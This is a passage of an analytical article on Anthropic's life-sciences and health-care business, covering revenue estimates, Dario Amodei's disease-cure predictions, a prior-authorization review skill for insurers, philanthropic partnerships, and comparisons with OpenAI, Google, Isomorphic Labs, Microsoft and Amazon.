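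A drug for a rare disease can still earn a lot. Zolgensma, Novartis' gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, another inherited disease that weakens children's muscles, has brought in more than $1 billion in a single year. But even $1.2 billion a year would be less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue at its current pace. To change its finances, Anthropic would need dozens of drugs like that, or one on the scale of Merck's cancer drug Keytruda, which had sales of $29.5 billion in 2024. Nothing Anthropic has announced is aimed at a market that large.

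### An illustration based on research spending

The table shows what Anthropic would earn if the big drugmakers spent a given share of their research and development budgets on Claude. It assumes those budgets total $175 billion a year, the middle of Narasimhan's range, and compares the result with $67.8 billion, Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter pace. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what share they spend now.

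| Share of research spending that goes to Claude | Anthropic's income per year | Compared with its current revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $175 million | 0.3% |
| 1% | $1.75 billion | 2.6% |
| 5% | $8.75 billion | 12.9% |

Earning one percent of drugmakers' research budgets seems achievable. A drugmaker with a research budget of $10 billion would pay $100 million a year. If it had 50,000 employees, that would be about $167 a month for each, which is within the price range of Anthropic's Max plans for individuals. An income of $1.75 billion would be more than a third of what Anthropic earned in 2025, and it looks small only because the rest of the company has grown so much since then.

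Reaching five percent would be much harder. Drugmakers spend most of their development money on human trials, and they have to pay the hospitals, doctors and manufacturers involved no matter what software they use. They would probably spend five percent on Claude only if it replaced a lot of staff or laboratory work, or clearly raised the share of drugs that succeed.

The illustration leaves out income from smaller biotech companies and from drugmakers' sales and legal departments, which don't pay for Claude from research budgets. Companies might also do more research if AI made it more productive. But Anthropic's total revenue is still rising. Sacra estimates that it had reached a pace of $80 billion a year by the end of October, which would already cut the share from 2.6% to 2.2%.

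Investors may have to wait a long time for Anthropic to report its life sciences revenue. US accounting rules generally require a company to report a separately managed division once it brings in 10% of revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, that would be $6.8 billion, or nearly 4% of the big drugmakers' research spending. Anthropic could publish the number earlier, and would have a good reason to if it was impressive.

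### Amodei's promise to investors

Anthropic's claims about disease became bolder as the listing approached. In the November video for prospective investors, Dario Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He added that AI could create "an age of miracles" if "we do this right", TechSpot reported.

The date is the hardest part to believe. Human trials and regulatory review take 10.5 years on average, so a typical drug would already have to be in trials to win approval by late 2036. Amodei argued in the 2024 essay that trials go much faster when a drug works extremely well. That could be true of some drugs, but somebody would still have to discover them soon, and cancer alone is hundreds of different diseases.

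Even a very good drug doesn't eliminate a disease. Doctors have had cheap, effective pills for high blood pressure and high cholesterol for decades, but heart disease is still the world's leading cause of death. Many people who need these pills are never diagnosed, can't get them, or stop taking them. Better drugs won't help with these problems, though AI might help with some of them in other ways.

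The reaction from medicine was mostly hostile. According to TechSpot, some experts agreed that AI could play an important part in fighting cancer and Alzheimer's but ruled out a complete cure within ten years because trials take so long. Rami Elghandour, a biotech executive, objected to such a promise in a pitch to investors and said it reeked "of desperation". Amodei may well believe the prediction, since he made similar ones before Anthropic had shares to sell to the public. But it is a poor guide to revenue in the next few years.

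### Investors, public image and a long-held aim

Before the listing, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was trying to raise investors' confidence by talking about a bigger push into health care and biology, according to Axios. Around that time, Amodei wrote on X that the company hoped for "incredible results in the coming years" and "some early glimmers in the coming months".

The timing of its announcements fits that account. In June, Anthropic disclosed its plan to go public, launched Claude Science and announced its own drug programmes. It announced the Mithril purchase and the results from its six partners the day after it filed the prospectus. The results took months of work, so Anthropic can't have invented the programme for the listing. But it could choose when to publish them, and it chose a week when investors were paying close attention.

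Public image is another possible motive. Many Americans blame AI companies for higher electricity bills and fear for their jobs, and some towns have tried to stop new data centres. Lloyd Price, the digital health adviser, called the industry's move into medicine "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play". Curing a disease would greatly help AI companies make the case for building data centres.

But this motive can conflict with earning money. Axios notes that drug companies are unpopular too, largely because of their prices. If Anthropic sold a muscular dystrophy drug for $2 million per patient, roughly the price of Zolgensma, it might make money but damage its reputation. Giving the drug away would improve its reputation but lose money.

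There is also good evidence that Amodei cared about this long before the company needed shareholders. He trained as a biophysicist and published his essay on curing disease two years before the listing. His father, Riccardo, whom he spoke about at the Nasdaq, had died even earlier. A few years after his death, the disease that killed him became about 95% curable, according to Singh (2026) in *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*. In an earlier interview, Dario Amodei put the gap at three or four years. Singh suggests judging Anthropic by how much it can shorten such delays.

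These motives can coexist, since a founder can sincerely want to cure diseases and also know that investors like to hear about it. Anthropic's spending is more informative than its statements, and so far it has spent little by its own standards. Its largest known purchase in the life sciences, Coefficient Bio, cost about $400 million in shares, which is less than 0.05% of what it has committed to computing. At that price, Anthropic can afford to work on diseases for years without earning anything from them, whether its main aim is cures or publicity.

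Outside investors can't force Anthropic to drop an unprofitable drug programme. Its founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's prospectus. Investors can still sell their shares, and a lower share price would hurt Anthropic, which pays its staff partly in shares and may have to raise more money for computing. Huamani describes shareholder pressure to make a profit as one of the contradictions in Anthropic's position. Cheap early research on rare diseases is unlikely to provoke much of that pressure, so a string of phase 3 trials at $255 million each would be a better test of how much Anthropic is willing to spend.

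## How Anthropic's approach to health care compares with its rivals'

Anthropic also sells Claude to hospitals and insurers, and this revenue doesn't depend on drug discovery. According to Huxiu, eight of the ten largest health care companies and nine of the ten largest drugmakers each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare for hospitals and insurers in January 2026, within a week of OpenAI's product for hospitals, as MedCity News noted. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI to many of the same buyers.

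### How Claude reviews a request for treatment

American insurers often won't pay for a scan, operation or expensive drug unless they approve it first, a step called prior authorization. The doctor's office sends in a form and medical records, and a reviewer at the insurer compares them with the plan's rules. Anthropic says this can take hours, and the patient has to wait.

Anthropic offers insurers a sample skill for the task, with a practice case in which a doctor wants to take a tissue sample from a 1.2-centimetre spot on a patient's right lung. The reviewer gives Claude the request form, the doctor's notes, the CT report, laboratory results and breathing tests.

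Claude first looks up the doctor in the National Provider Identifier Registry, the official list of US health care providers. It checks the diagnosis codes against ICD-10, the standard catalogue of diseases, and the procedure codes against Medicare's fee schedule. Then it searches Medicare's database of national and local coverage rules for a policy on lung biopsies. Claude compares the patient's records with each requirement in that policy and drafts a recommendation with its reasons. It warns the reviewer if it has less than 60% confidence in the clinical details it extracted.

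A person at the insurer then confirms, rejects or overrides the recommendation. Anthropic's *How to use the Prior Auth Review sample skill with Claude* says a human reviewer should verify the initial checks too. After the insurer decides, Claude writes the letter to the doctor and saves a record of how the insurer reached its decision.

In *Prior Authorization Review Skill*, Anthropic promises to cut a review from 30–60 minutes to under 5. But its estimates for the two stages add up to 4–6 minutes, which leaves almost no time for a careful reviewer to read the evidence. Anthropic doesn't support the promise with a test on real requests.

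Copies of the *Prior Authorization Review Skill* also differ on whether Claude may recommend refusing to cover treatment. In one, Claude automatically denies a request if the doctor isn't in the registry, a code is invalid or the patient doesn't meet the criteria. According to another copy's readme file, Claude by default recommends only approving a request or holding it for more information, and nothing is final until a person acts. Insurers can edit the rules in both, so patients' protection depends largely on the insurer. Private insurers also have to add their own coverage rules, because the skill reads only Medicare's.

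Human approval can become a formality. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim that a computer system had marked for rejection. If an insurer expects a reviewer to finish in five minutes, that reviewer's approval could also become a formality.

Anthropic also sells to the other side of these disputes. Hospitals can use Claude to write appeals against denied claims, and insurers can use it to process those appeals. Both would save time on each letter, but that may lead to more letters. Axios reports that AI is already raising health care costs in a similar way, through software that documents care more thoroughly.

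Patients are a smaller part of the business. In the United States, Pro and Max subscribers can connect their medical records, test results and phone health data to Claude, which will explain them or suggest questions for a doctor. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data.

At launch, the evidence for Claude's medical ability came from tests of medical calculations and simulated clinical tasks. R&D World noted that no independent comparisons with doctors exist for these tests. Because the product mostly handles forms, a count of its wrong recommendations on real requests would be more useful than such comparisons.

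### Free tools for poorer countries

OpenEvidence is an American company whose software answers doctors' questions from published research and treatment guidelines. On September 22, 2026, the company and Anthropic announced a free version for health professionals in about 100 low- and middle-income countries, including Uganda, Haiti and Mongolia. Anthropic supplies models, engineers, usage credits and money, according to Huxiu, while OpenEvidence adapts the service to local diseases and available treatments. *Anthropic Is Taking Medical AI Global With a New Partnership* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the companies didn't disclose financial terms.

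OpenEvidence has a large following among doctors, which Anthropic lacks. In a survey of 1,000 physicians published in December 2025, 45% used OpenEvidence, 15.6% ChatGPT and 3% Claude, according to EMARKETER's *Anthropic debuts Claude for Healthcare as competition heats up*. The survey predates Claude for Healthcare, but closing a gap that wide with a separate app would take years.

The Gates Foundation agreement is broader, committing $200 million over four years to health, education and economic mobility, with most emphasis on health in poorer countries. Researchers will use Claude to look for vaccine candidates against diseases such as polio, and treatments for preeclampsia (a dangerous complication of pregnancy) and HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. HPV kills about 350,000 people a year, 90% of them in low- and middle-income countries. Another project will make malaria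 and tuberculosis forecasts easier for health workers to use.

Anthropic describes its work with the Gates Foundation as extending AI's benefits "in areas where markets alone will not". Its share is around half of the $200 million, in staff time and Claude credits, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic joins Gates Foundation on $200m health AI pledge*. That is about $25 million a year, roughly what Anthropic earned every three hours in the third quarter, and credits usually cost a company less to provide than their list price. But the agreement is four times the size of the foundation's $50 million deal with OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million*.

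Both projects are largely philanthropic. They might eventually bring Anthropic paying customers, and they certainly help its reputation, but it isn't obvious how a free service for doctors in Sudan would help justify a trillion-dollar valuation. Anthropic acknowledges that many effects of its charitable projects will take time to appear.

### OpenAI sells to nearly everyone

OpenAI has a separate product for each group in health care. ChatGPT Health, introduced in January 2026, lets people add their medical records and data from services such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal. OpenAI encrypts conversations in ChatGPT Health, keeps them separate from other chats and doesn't use them for training, according to *AI Giants Vie for Healthcare Dollars*. At launch, free and paid users could join a waiting list, except in the European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

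OpenAI was already introducing ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for hospitals, at Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai when Anthropic announced its own product, Clinical Trials Arena reported. In April, OpenAI added ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free to any verified physician, nurse practitioner, physician assistant or pharmacist in the United States, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*.

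OpenAI's advantage is its reach. Huxiu counts 230 million ChatGPT users who ask about health, and says the medical version can read patient records through Epic, a system with records on more than 300 million American patients. OpenAI can read a hospital's records only if the hospital grants access. Free products earn nothing directly, but a doctor who likes ChatGPT may persuade a hospital to buy it.

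OpenAI sells drug companies GPT-Rosalind, a line of life sciences models that first appeared in April. Its software extensions connect researchers to more than 50 scientific databases, and Novo Nordisk joined the programme in June, according to Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026). Amgen and Moderna are also partners. OpenAI limits access to approved organisations, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September 11, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

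Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026) reports that Rosalind costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Those prices are a quarter higher than Opus 5.5's and over a third lower than Mythos 5.2's. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per project if it needs more tokens for the same task.

OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for academic laboratories on October 15. Five days later, OpenAI said it had acquired Orchestra Bio, whose software helps drug companies coordinate work between departments and outside partners. Claude did much the same job at Mithril, so OpenAI and Anthropic evidently both see money in reducing operational delays. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on October 30, describes safety tests of a newer Rosalind model.

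### Google and Isomorphic build the specialist models

Google has spent years developing AI models for particular scientific problems, including AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, and AlphaFold. Google gives away MedGemma 1.5, a medical model, for research and commercial use, according to CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*. Google can still earn money when a hospital runs such a model or stores its data on Google Cloud.

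Google's parent company, Alphabet, does its drug discovery through Isomorphic Labs, founded in 2021 and led by Demis Hassabis, who also runs Google DeepMind. Isomorphic has its own drug programmes in cancer and immunology and designs molecules for drugmakers. On November 17, 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion from investors including Alphabet. That brought the total from its three announced funding rounds to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

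Two days later, on the morning Anthropic's shares began trading, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a research collaboration with MSD, as Merck is known outside the United States and Canada. Isomorphic will use MSD's data to design small molecules for a type of cancer, and MSD will develop and sell any resulting drug. Isomorphic will receive an upfront payment, milestone payments and a royalty on sales, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026).

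In its first two deals, in January 2024, Isomorphic received $45 million upfront from Eli Lilly and $37.5 million from Novartis. Isomorphic said at the time that milestones could add up to $1.7 billion from Lilly and $1.2 billion from Novartis. Less than 3% of the possible total was guaranteed, and most of the rest depends on molecules that may never work. Novartis expanded its agreement a year later, which suggests it was satisfied, and Johnson & Johnson signed its own in January 2026.

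None of Isomorphic's drugs has entered human trials. The company first aimed to start trials by the end of 2025, then moved the goal to the end of 2026. In November it reported positive preclinical results but released no data, and it didn't say which drug would enter trials first or when.

### Microsoft writes notes and Amazon automates offices

Microsoft's main health care product is Dragon Copilot, which drafts clinical notes from doctors' conversations with patients. Hospitals pay for it because doctors otherwise spend hours typing, and it works inside the hospitals' existing record systems. Anthropic supplies models to developers who want to build similar tools but doesn't offer one itself.

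Microsoft is also working on diagnosis. Its research system MAI-DxO solved 85.5% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 experienced doctors averaged about 20%, Huxiu reports. The doctors were at a disadvantage because Microsoft didn't let them consult colleagues or books. The cases were also chosen for publication because they were unusual, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would compare with doctors in everyday practice.

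Amazon sells Amazon Connect Health, a set of agents for administrative work. It claims they can automate up to 80% of that work, though the figure probably depends heavily on which tasks a clinic counts. Amazon also owns One Medical, a chain of clinics that now uses AI for medical coding, so it earns money from treating patients and can test its software with its own staff.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, but they also own shares in it and sell Claude through their cloud services. Amazon owns 23.8% of Anthropic's shares, according to Huxiu, and Google and Microsoft bought shares in the private sale in November. If a hospital chooses Claude over Microsoft's or Google's own models, those two companies can still earn something from it.

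### Should one model operate the tools or should a company build them?

Anthropic trains a general model and lets it operate specialist models built by others. Claude Science can run OpenFold3 and replace it when a better model comes out. The same Claude can also read the literature, analyse the results and draft the report. This suits drug companies well because predicting how a molecule binds is a small part of their work. Enveda's faster document review, for example, was one of the clearest savings any of Anthropic's partners reported.

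MAI-DxO, a diagnosis system from rival Microsoft, also supports this approach. It organises general models, rather than models trained only on medicine, into a panel that orders tests and debates the answers. Microsoft got its best result with OpenAI's o3.

Isomorphic has the best argument for building specialist models. Its drug design engine, IsoDDE, placed small molecules correctly in about half of the hardest cases, where the molecules and proteins least resembled its training data, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. Claude can't run IsoDDE because Isomorphic keeps it private. Claude's users may get results closer to AlphaFold 3's if they use OpenFold3, an open-source attempt to reproduce that model. Better specialist models would probably matter a lot, since Claude relied heavily on such models in Anthropic's protein campaign.

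The figures for IsoDDE come from Isomorphic, and the system's lead narrowed on more familiar structures. Better binding predictions also don't help researchers choose a drug target.

Rosalind, a general model adapted to biology, falls between the two approaches. In OpenAI's own medicinal chemistry test, the June version scored 27.5%, compared with 25.1% for the general GPT-5.5. It also used 31% fewer tokens in genomics. That reduction is useful, but a new general model could easily make up the 2.4-point difference in chemistry.

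Medical exam scores don't help much in choosing between the approaches. OpenEvidence's Darwin model achieved the first perfect score on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). But leading general models had already scored above 90% for years, and MedQA is multiple choice, unlike the hardest questions doctors face.

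### Is it better to sell tools or own drugs?

Selling tools is safer than developing drugs, because Anthropic gets paid now even if every drug its customers are working on fails, and it can sell the same model to all of them. Insurers, hospitals and drugmakers share the cost of developing Claude with millions of programmers. Isomorphic has to pay for its models from investors' money and a few partnerships until a drug succeeds.

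But a successful drug can be worth far more than the software that helped design it. Schrödinger's chemistry software contributed to zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill now before the FDA, and Schrödinger also owned shares in Nimbus, the company that discovered it. Takeda bought the drug in 2023 for $4 billion upfront. Schrödinger received about $147 million for its stake, almost as much as it earned from all its software customers that year.

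That was an unusually good outcome. At the trial costs given earlier, Isomorphic's new $5 billion would pay for roughly four approvals if the company spent all of it on trials. It could get more if its molecules fail less often, as its investors are betting they will. Partners such as MSD will also pay for some of the trials. Isomorphic's mixture of partnerships and its own drugs therefore seems sensible for a company that thinks it has the best models.

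Anthropic mostly sells tools, and has two small drug programmes. This suits it for now, because it has no specialist model as strong as IsoDDE is reported to be, and larger programmes would worry its customers. But if Claude became very good at choosing drug targets, selling it by the token would leave most of the value with those customers.

### Where Anthropic is ahead or behind

The table compares the companies based on what they have published. Few of them have tested their products against each other, so the last column is a judgement.

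| Rival | Main source of health income | Anthropic's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and charges for use | About level in research tools; behind with doctors and patients |
| Google | Cloud services | Behind in specialist models |
| Isomorphic Labs | Upfront and milestone payments | Behind in molecular prediction and in progress towards trials; ahead in published laboratory data |
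| Microsoft | Software for hospitals | Behind in clinical notes and published tests of diagnosis |
| Amazon | Cloud services and its own clinics | Unclear, as neither has published a good test of administrative work |

Anthropic has a real lead over Isomorphic in published laboratory data, because outside laboratories tested Anthropic's protein designs and Anthropic reported the failures too. Isomorphic may well have better molecules, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

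The gap with OpenAI is smaller. In 2025 OpenAI and the biotech company Retro Biosciences reported that a custom model had redesigned proteins used to turn adult cells back into stem cells, and that the new versions had much stronger effects in the laboratory than the natural ones. More recently, nearly 2,000 Rosalind agents took 32 minutes to analyse how disrupting 1,947 genes affected mouse brains, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). Their proposed explanations still need to be tested in the laboratory, as does the function of the enzyme system that Claude's agents helped to find in September.

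Isomorphic would be about two years ahead of Anthropic in developing its own drugs if it met its goal of starting trials by the end of 2026. Both are well behind Insilico and Generate Biomedicines, which already have drugs in phase 3 trials.
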